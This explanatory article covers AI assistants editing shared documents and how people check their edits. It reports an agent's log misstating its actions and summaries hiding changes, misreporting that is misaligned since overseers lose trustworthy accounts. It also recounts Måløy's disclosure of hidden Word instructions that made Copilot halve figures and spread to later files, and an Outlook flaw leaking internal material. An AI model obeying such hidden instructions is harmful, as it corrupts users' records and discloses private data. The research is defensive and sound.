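Comments make this harder to prevent. When a user asks Gemini to rewrite an introduction to address a reviewer's feedback, Gemini is supposed to do what the reviewer wrote, so developers can't solve the problem by making the model ignore every request it finds in a comment.

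### The Copilot incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot alter another person's report. In his demonstration, Copilot halved the report's financial figures and copied the instructions into the finished file, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. That file could then affect the next document in the same way. The instructions could spread only when someone used Copilot with an affected file.

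Måløy told Microsoft about the problem on 6 March, and the company tried twice to fix it. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that his original instructions had stopped working by early April, but a revised version worked. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot in Word to a newer model, and Måløy had bypassed that fix by the next day.

Microsoft responded that it blocks malicious instructions at several points, and that customers should be cautious with unknown content and review what Copilot produces. Neither outlet reported that anyone had used the method in a real attack, or that Microsoft had fully fixed the problem.

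A complete fix is difficult because the model has to read a text to judge whether it is malicious, and by then the text may already be influencing the judgement. Google says of its own products that this isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Gemini checks for threats before it carries out an action and can leave out suspicious content or block the action.

Hidden instructions are more dangerous when the assistant can also read private files. Måløy found a separate flaw in Outlook that let an outsider's email make Copilot insert internal material into a reply to that outsider. An attacker could use this flaw to cause the kind of disclosure that Maya made by accident.

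### What can a preview catch?

A preview lets users catch a disclosure that is visible in the text. Maya would probably have noticed the 21 cents if she had read the draft as Pavel would. But neither company describes a preview that lists who will be able to read the new text, so Maya has to remember that one of the readers works for a supplier.

A preview can't show what the assistant read but left out. Maya's inbox might contain an email about replacing Pavel's company next year. After reading it, the assistant could change "our long-term supplier" to "our current supplier" in the plan. Maya would see nothing confidential in the new phrase, but Pavel might wonder why the wording changed.

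Gemini lists the files behind an answer under "Sources", which could alert Maya to the email, but Google warns that Gemini may miss a source it used or make one up. A file that a user adds as a source stays active for the whole conversation, so someone who has asked about a salary spreadsheet should start a new conversation before using Gemini on a document that others can read.

Previews are a weak defence against hidden instructions. A reviewer will notice a halved sales figure only by comparing it with the original. In Måløy's demonstration, the instructions were invisible to human readers, so reading the finished report carefully wouldn't have revealed them.

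Måløy advises users to treat every document from outside as untrusted, check it before using it with Copilot, and review everything Copilot has touched. The Next Web comments that this is "not far from doing the work yourself". Keeping outside files away from the assistant may be more practical for a contract or a budget. Choosing the sources by hand isn't enough if file search stays on, because Copilot could find the malicious document on its own, according to iTnews.

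### What can administrators control?

A Google administrator can stop Gemini from searching Gmail, Drive, Calendar or Chat, either for everyone or for particular groups. All four are on by default, and Google recommends leaving them on so that the AI features work well. Even with one turned off, Gemini can still read the open document and any file the user refers to in a prompt, according to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*.

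If the owner of a Drive file doesn't let a colleague download, copy or print it, Gemini can't read the file for that colleague. The finance team could have protected its price spreadsheet this way and still let Maya open it herself.

Both companies also support data loss prevention rules, which detect sensitive information and block certain uses of it. Google applies an organisation's rules to text from Gemini when a user inserts it into an email or document, but doesn't say whether they also apply to comment replies. In a public preview, Microsoft extended such rules to Copilot in Word, where they can block Copilot from processing a labelled document or retrieving a labelled file that the user mentions in a prompt.

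These rules work only if someone has labelled the file or defined in advance what counts as sensitive. Software can recognise a credit card number by its format, but is much less likely to recognise "room up to 21 cents" as a secret.

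## Which editor designs help people check an assistant's edits?

The best-tested design warns writers when a suggested edit adds a new fact and helps them look that fact up. In a small experiment, it raised the share of inaccurate suggestions that people kept out of their emails from 23% to 44%. A separate check of the AI's text afterwards caught more, but about a quarter of the errors got past both checks.

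There is much less evidence for tracked changes, previews, undo and other familiar features. Researchers have mostly asked whether people like these features, not whether they help people find more errors.

How much a feature helps probably depends on the kind of error. Suppose a customer-service guide says, "Refunds take about five days if the customer has a receipt." Paul asks the assistant to tidy the sentence, and it suggests, "Refunds take five days, as consumer law requires." Paul can see by comparing the two sentences that "about" and the receipt condition are gone, but he has to look up whether the law requires refunds within five days.

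### How InkSync handles an edit

InkSync is an experimental editor built around OpenAI's GPT-4. Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, described it three years before Philippe Laban's DELEGATE-52 study of damaged documents. It works like this:

1. The writer asks for a change in a chat panel. The model answers with a list of separate edits, each containing the exact old text, the new text and a flag that says whether the edit adds information.
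2. The software finds the old text in the draft and marks the deleted and inserted words in colour. If the writer has changed that text in the meantime, the software drops the edit.
3. If an edit adds information, a warning appears beside the "Accept" and "Dismiss" buttons, along with a "Verify" button.
4. When the writer clicks "Verify", the software suggests web searches. The writer runs them, can label the edit "Verified", "Incorrect" or "Not Sure", and decides whether to accept it.
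5. Later, an auditor, who may be someone else, opens a view that highlights all the AI text still in the document. Text that added information is yellow and the rest is grey. The auditor can check and label each piece in the same way.

The flag seems to work well for additions. When the researchers labelled 200 edits by hand, they agreed with it 97.5% of the time. But it only marks new information, so it misses a lost condition. Paul would get a warning about the consumer law claim, but he might remove that claim without noticing that the edit had also dropped the receipt condition. The audit view has the same weakness, because a deleted word leaves nothing to highlight.

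### About one email in eight had a major error

In their first study, Laban and colleagues asked US office workers to edit sales emails for an invented travel agency. Participants had five minutes to make each email more professional and tailor it to a customer and a destination, such as a retired person with limited mobility going to Singapore. Each person used three of six versions of the editor, which ranged from one with no AI to one with all of InkSync's editing tools. None of the versions had the warnings or the audit.

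The researchers recruited 55 people and excluded three whose sessions coincided with an OpenAI outage. They checked 192 emails for factual errors, although 52 people editing three emails each would have produced only 156. They counted 22 major errors (12%) and 53 minor ones (28%). One email recommended swimming at Iguazu Falls, where swimming isn't allowed. Another suggested that the customer with limited mobility go cycling.

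The AI wasn't responsible for all of these errors. The rate of major errors was about 15% when people could converse with the assistant, 6% when they couldn't, and 9% when they edited the emails entirely by hand. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers checked only for errors on a list that GPT-4 drew up.

### What did the warnings and the audit catch?

In the second study, 35 people edited similar emails about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, places the researchers expected them to know less well. A hidden instruction made the assistant put subtle errors in about half of its suggestions. Participants edited one email without the warnings and another with them. They then had five minutes to audit an email from one of the two tasks.

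| | Without warnings | With warnings and search help |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate edits suggested per email | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted per email | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The paper's introduction overstates the second result by describing it as a 44% cut in the number of inaccurate edits accepted. That number fell by about a quarter, from 2.3 to 1.7 per email. The 44% is the share of inaccurate suggestions that people kept out with help, compared with 23% without it.

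Checking a suggestion took 44 seconds on average. At that pace, checking 60 edits would take 44 minutes. Participants checked only about two of the six suggestions they received per email. They ran at least one of the suggested searches in 94% of their checks, so the searches were probably convenient.

Everyone seems to have edited without the warnings first, so practice or growing suspicion may explain part of the improvement. Laban and colleagues also don't report how many accurate suggestions people turned down. If the warnings made people reject more suggestions of every kind, people also lost some useful edits.

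### How many errors would get past both checks?

Of 100 inaccurate suggestions, about 77 would end up in the text with neither the warnings nor an audit, compared with about 56 with the warnings.

With the warnings and an audit together, people rejected or flagged 73% of all the inaccurate edits, including those that writers rejected while editing. Of the 56 errors per 100 that writers left in, the auditors caught about 29, or roughly half, so about 27 would remain.

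Even 27 may be optimistic for a real document. The auditors only had to mark errors, and someone would still have to fix them. They had just done two tasks with an assistant that made frequent mistakes, so they knew what to look for. The researchers also chose only emails with at least five accepted AI edits, so the sample wasn't random.

The emails were only 100 to 400 words long, and each had a single author. A team could use the audit view to divide the work, with one person accepting edits and another checking the claims, though nobody seems to have tried this. A "Verified" label would at least show the second person that someone had considered the claim, which "Approve" alone doesn't.

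### People can find errors faster without finding more of them

A more recent experiment gives designers of review screens reason for caution. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from an AI agent that searches the web. A question might, for example, require the agent to compare prices across several sites. The standard display showed a log of the agent's steps with screenshots.

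The new display added a list of what a correct answer needed, with a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross beside each item. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, and clicking an item took people to the evidence. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
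| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two extra correct judgements out of 48, both about right answers, which people had sometimes rejected with the standard display. The averages in the paper imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display helped them catch errors faster but didn't help them catch more.

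People's confidence rose most when they were wrong. The researchers suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. They had prepared the lists by hand, following the agent's own account of its work, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met would get a tick. In InkSync, by contrast, a person applied the "Verified" label after considering the claim.

With only 12 people, the experiment could have missed a real improvement in accuracy, and judging a web search isn't the same as reviewing a paragraph. But an editor that puts a reassuring badge on its own edits could cause the same false confidence. To find out, a company would have to plant errors and count how many users catch, because users may report feeling more confident whether or not they catch more errors.

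### The designs in today's editors

Much of the evidence on more familiar features comes from TreeWriter, an editor that divides a document into small linked sections. When its assistant proposes a change, a window shows the original text on the left and the marked-up changes on the right, and the user has to confirm them. In *TreeWriter*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) had 12 university students use the editor to revise a 4,000-word article and write an essay, and do the same kinds of task in Google Docs with Gemini.

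The table shows the closest test of each common design.

| Design | Who or what took part | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level marks | 52 and 35 office workers using InkSync | Errors, but with no test of the marks alone |
| Side-by-side comparison | 12 students using TreeWriter | Sense of control, not accuracy |
| Preview before acceptance | The same students; 35 office workers using InkSync without warnings | Sense of control; errors accepted |
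| Change summary | 12 technology workers judging a web agent | Accuracy, but not on documents |
| Undo | No test found | Nothing |
| Limits on the passage | The 12 students; four AI models | Sense of control; accuracy of the AI models |
| Sorting comments | AI models labelling peer reviews | Agreement on the labels |

### Do word-level tracked changes reduce errors?

Tracked changes show exactly which words changed, which should help people catch errors like the missing receipt. No published experiment seems to compare tracked changes with unmarked edits and count the errors people miss.

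InkSync provides some indirect evidence, because it marks changes word by word even when its warnings are off. In the second study, people who saw only these marks accepted about 77% of the inaccurate edits. Marks alone were a poor defence against invented facts about Madagascar, because they don't show whether a new fact is true.

The first study included a rough comparison of two designs. Some people used a chat assistant whose edits appeared as marks in the email. Others got advice in the chat window and had to copy or type it in themselves. People rated marked edits 4.3 out of 5 for ease of integration, compared with 3.2 for the chat window, and those with marked edits also worked faster. But the researchers found 15 minor errors in the 30 emails with marked edits and six in the 29 without. They found five major errors in each group.

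The difference in minor errors may be due to chance, or it may have arisen because the emails with marked edits contained more recommendations that could be wrong. Copying the advice by hand may also have made people read it. If so, an editor that makes edits easier to accept could remove this unintended check.

### Do previews and side-by-side comparisons help?

The students rated TreeWriter 5.0 out of 7 for control over edits and Google Docs 3.75. One said the highlighted changes saved time and effort. Another, working in Google Docs, asked whether they could use a separate program to compare the versions.

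Zhang and colleagues found that many students often accepted suggestions without looking closely, even though every change had to go through the comparison window. The study didn't measure how many errors the students caught. There is better evidence for requiring a written reason for each decision than for relying on people to check a preview.

The comparison can still help someone who reads it. One student writing about plagiarism noticed that TreeWriter's assistant had changed the word to "cheating". A two-column display should expose this kind of change because it shows the original word beside the new one.

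The ratings are weak evidence about Google Docs today because the students used the version available in 2025, before Google introduced Gemini's current suggested edits. They complained that the assistant sometimes inserted text in the wrong place. The two editors also differed in many ways besides the comparison window, including the AI model.

The researchers then had eight academics use TreeWriter for two months to write a long review article and two grant proposals together. This is one of the few trials of such a design in shared documents, but it measured opinions rather than errors. The version tested had no chat assistant, only buttons for tasks such as turning an outline into a paragraph. Participants liked being able to assign sections to different people, but one said it was hard to tell human text from AI text in a section somebody else had written. The comparison window had helped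 whoever accepted a change, but it left no obvious sign to later readers that the text came from the AI.

### A summary of changes can leave out the important one

After Copilot edits a document in Word, the user may see a summary of the changes. For Paul's sentence, the summary might be "Shortened the refund policy and clarified the legal basis", which doesn't mention the missing receipt.

*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) describes two ways a model's summary can fail to reveal a change. The researchers asked a language model to summarise a program before and after they made a small change to it. Sometimes the second summary still described the original program. In one example, it said the code checked whether a list had more than one item, when the altered code checked whether it had fewer than one. In other cases, both summaries were accurate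 but too vague to reveal the change.

An agent's record of its own work can also be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 people use the standard display before building their new one. One person had asked the agent to order food. The log showed that it had added three items to the basket, and the person believed this, but the basket contained only two.

The researchers then tested three kinds of summary on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. People identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is weak because each summary came with different questions. Still, people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed reasonable. For example, a flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it copied the wrong price.

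For a document, a more useful summary would probably list every number, name, date, condition and promise that the assistant changed, with the old wording beside the new. "Removed the requirement for a receipt" is harder to overlook than "shortened". Nobody seems to have tested such a list, and the reader would still depend on the model to make it complete.

### Undo helps only after someone finds the error

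Apparently no one has published a test of whether undo reduces errors in the final text. Like the version history, undo can't help Paul if he doesn't notice the missing receipt.

Undo also gets harder to use once colleagues have made later changes. TreeWriter gives each accepted AI change a descriptive label in the version history, which should make it easier to find the one to undo. InkSync's audit view might help more, because it shows people which text to reconsider before they know anything is wrong.

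A reliable undo button could make people less careful about accepting edits, because they expect to be able to reverse them. This is speculation, but the possibility matters for Copilot's direct edits in Word, where undo may be the main protection.

### Smaller edits are easier to check, at least for AI models

An editor can limit the assistant to the passage the user selects, which protects the rest of the document. In TreeWriter, each edit applied to one small section, and some students said this helped them control how much changed.

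Small edits may also be easier to judge. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". Four AI models then judged whether the passage still meant the same thing. In one version, only that expression had changed. In the other, the altered sentence was the same, but another model had reworded everything around it.

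DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the change was the only edit and 60 of 77 when the rest of the passage was reworded too. GLM 5.3 Flash, the most careful of the four models, wrongly approved none of 74 and 18 of 78, respectively. In one case, DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit. In the reworded passage, it identified the same change but called it "minor" and approved it.

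These judges were AI models, and people may behave differently, but tracked changes could easily cause them a similar problem. The colour draws attention to a single replaced word, but if the assistant rewords the whole paragraph, nearly everything is coloured and "exactly" looks no more important than a new comma. It is probably safer to ask for content corrections and style improvements in separate requests.

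A checklist also helped the models. When Kaliutau told them to check each claim for changes in certainty, frequency, scope and so on, three of the four approved at most one altered passage each. The fourth, Gemma, still approved 19 of 80. The checklist may have made some models too strict. GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages whose only change was an added heading, but the experiment didn't test how often the checklist led models to reject good rewrites.

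A short edit can still contain a wrong number. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a tool that revises scientific papers only one line at a time and also uses automatic checks. On the writing platform that uses the tool, one check compares the numbers in a paper's tables with the records of the experiments. In 45 of 157 cases, it found a number in a table that wasn't in the records. The tool's author works for the platform, but this check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Most office reports have no such records to compare with.

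Limiting the assistant to one passage can leave related text out of date, because a new refund period may need correcting on other pages too. The models in Kikuta's tests already tended to miss such updates. A more cautious rule, which kept a change only if all five of a model's attempts agreed on it, lowered the share of completely correct revisions by 13 to 21 percentage points, mainly because it discarded necessary edits. A reasonable compromise would be to let the assistant read the whole document but change only the selected passage, and list the other places that may need attention.

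### Can software decide which comments need a person?

A document with 80 comments may contain 60 about commas and spelling. *Agent-Driven Integration of Editorial Feedback and Redlining for Productivity Suites* (Lunney and Start, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents read each comment and propose to apply it, reject it or pass it to a person. The system logs the agents' changes, and the document's author handles whatever is left. The paper is a technical description of the idea and doesn't report an experiment.

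The nearest evidence comes from academic peer review. In *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026), several AI models labeled reviewers' comments on 500 conference papers. The models agreed well on the broad type of comment, such as whether it checked what a paper did or judged why it mattered. Their agreement was above 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five people checked the labels on a sample of comments. The finer details of a comment still needed human oversight.

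The type of comment doesn't show how important the change is. "Change five to seven" looks as minor as a spelling correction, but in Paul's guide it would give the company two more days to pay every refund. A sorting system would have to assess a change's consequences as well as its size, and nobody seems to have tested whether one can do this in ordinary office documents.

Another approach is to sort the edits instead of the comments. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, which picks out the parts of an AI-written code change that most need review and ranks them by severity. Its developers built it because existing AI reviewers produced too many remarks about style and too few about correctness. They tested it by comparing its remarks with those in a benchmark, so it isn't clear whether human reviewers would catch more errors with it. Reviewers might also stop reading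 the parts it doesn't highlight.

In *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for writing scientific papers, AI reviewers can point out problems but can't approve anything. The manuscript's owner decides, and the system records whether they approved the text, rejected it, asked for a revision or overruled the AI. The agents in Lehmann's study could also only comment. Paper Pilot's design saves less time than automatic sorting because the owner still has to deal with every remark.

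Automatic rejection is probably the riskiest part of Lunney and Start's idea, because if the assistant rejects a good comment, the author may never know that a colleague objected. A bad comment that the assistant applies is at least visible in the text. A team that wants to try sorting comments this way could let the assistant apply spelling and formatting corrections, and have a person read every comment it marks for rejection.
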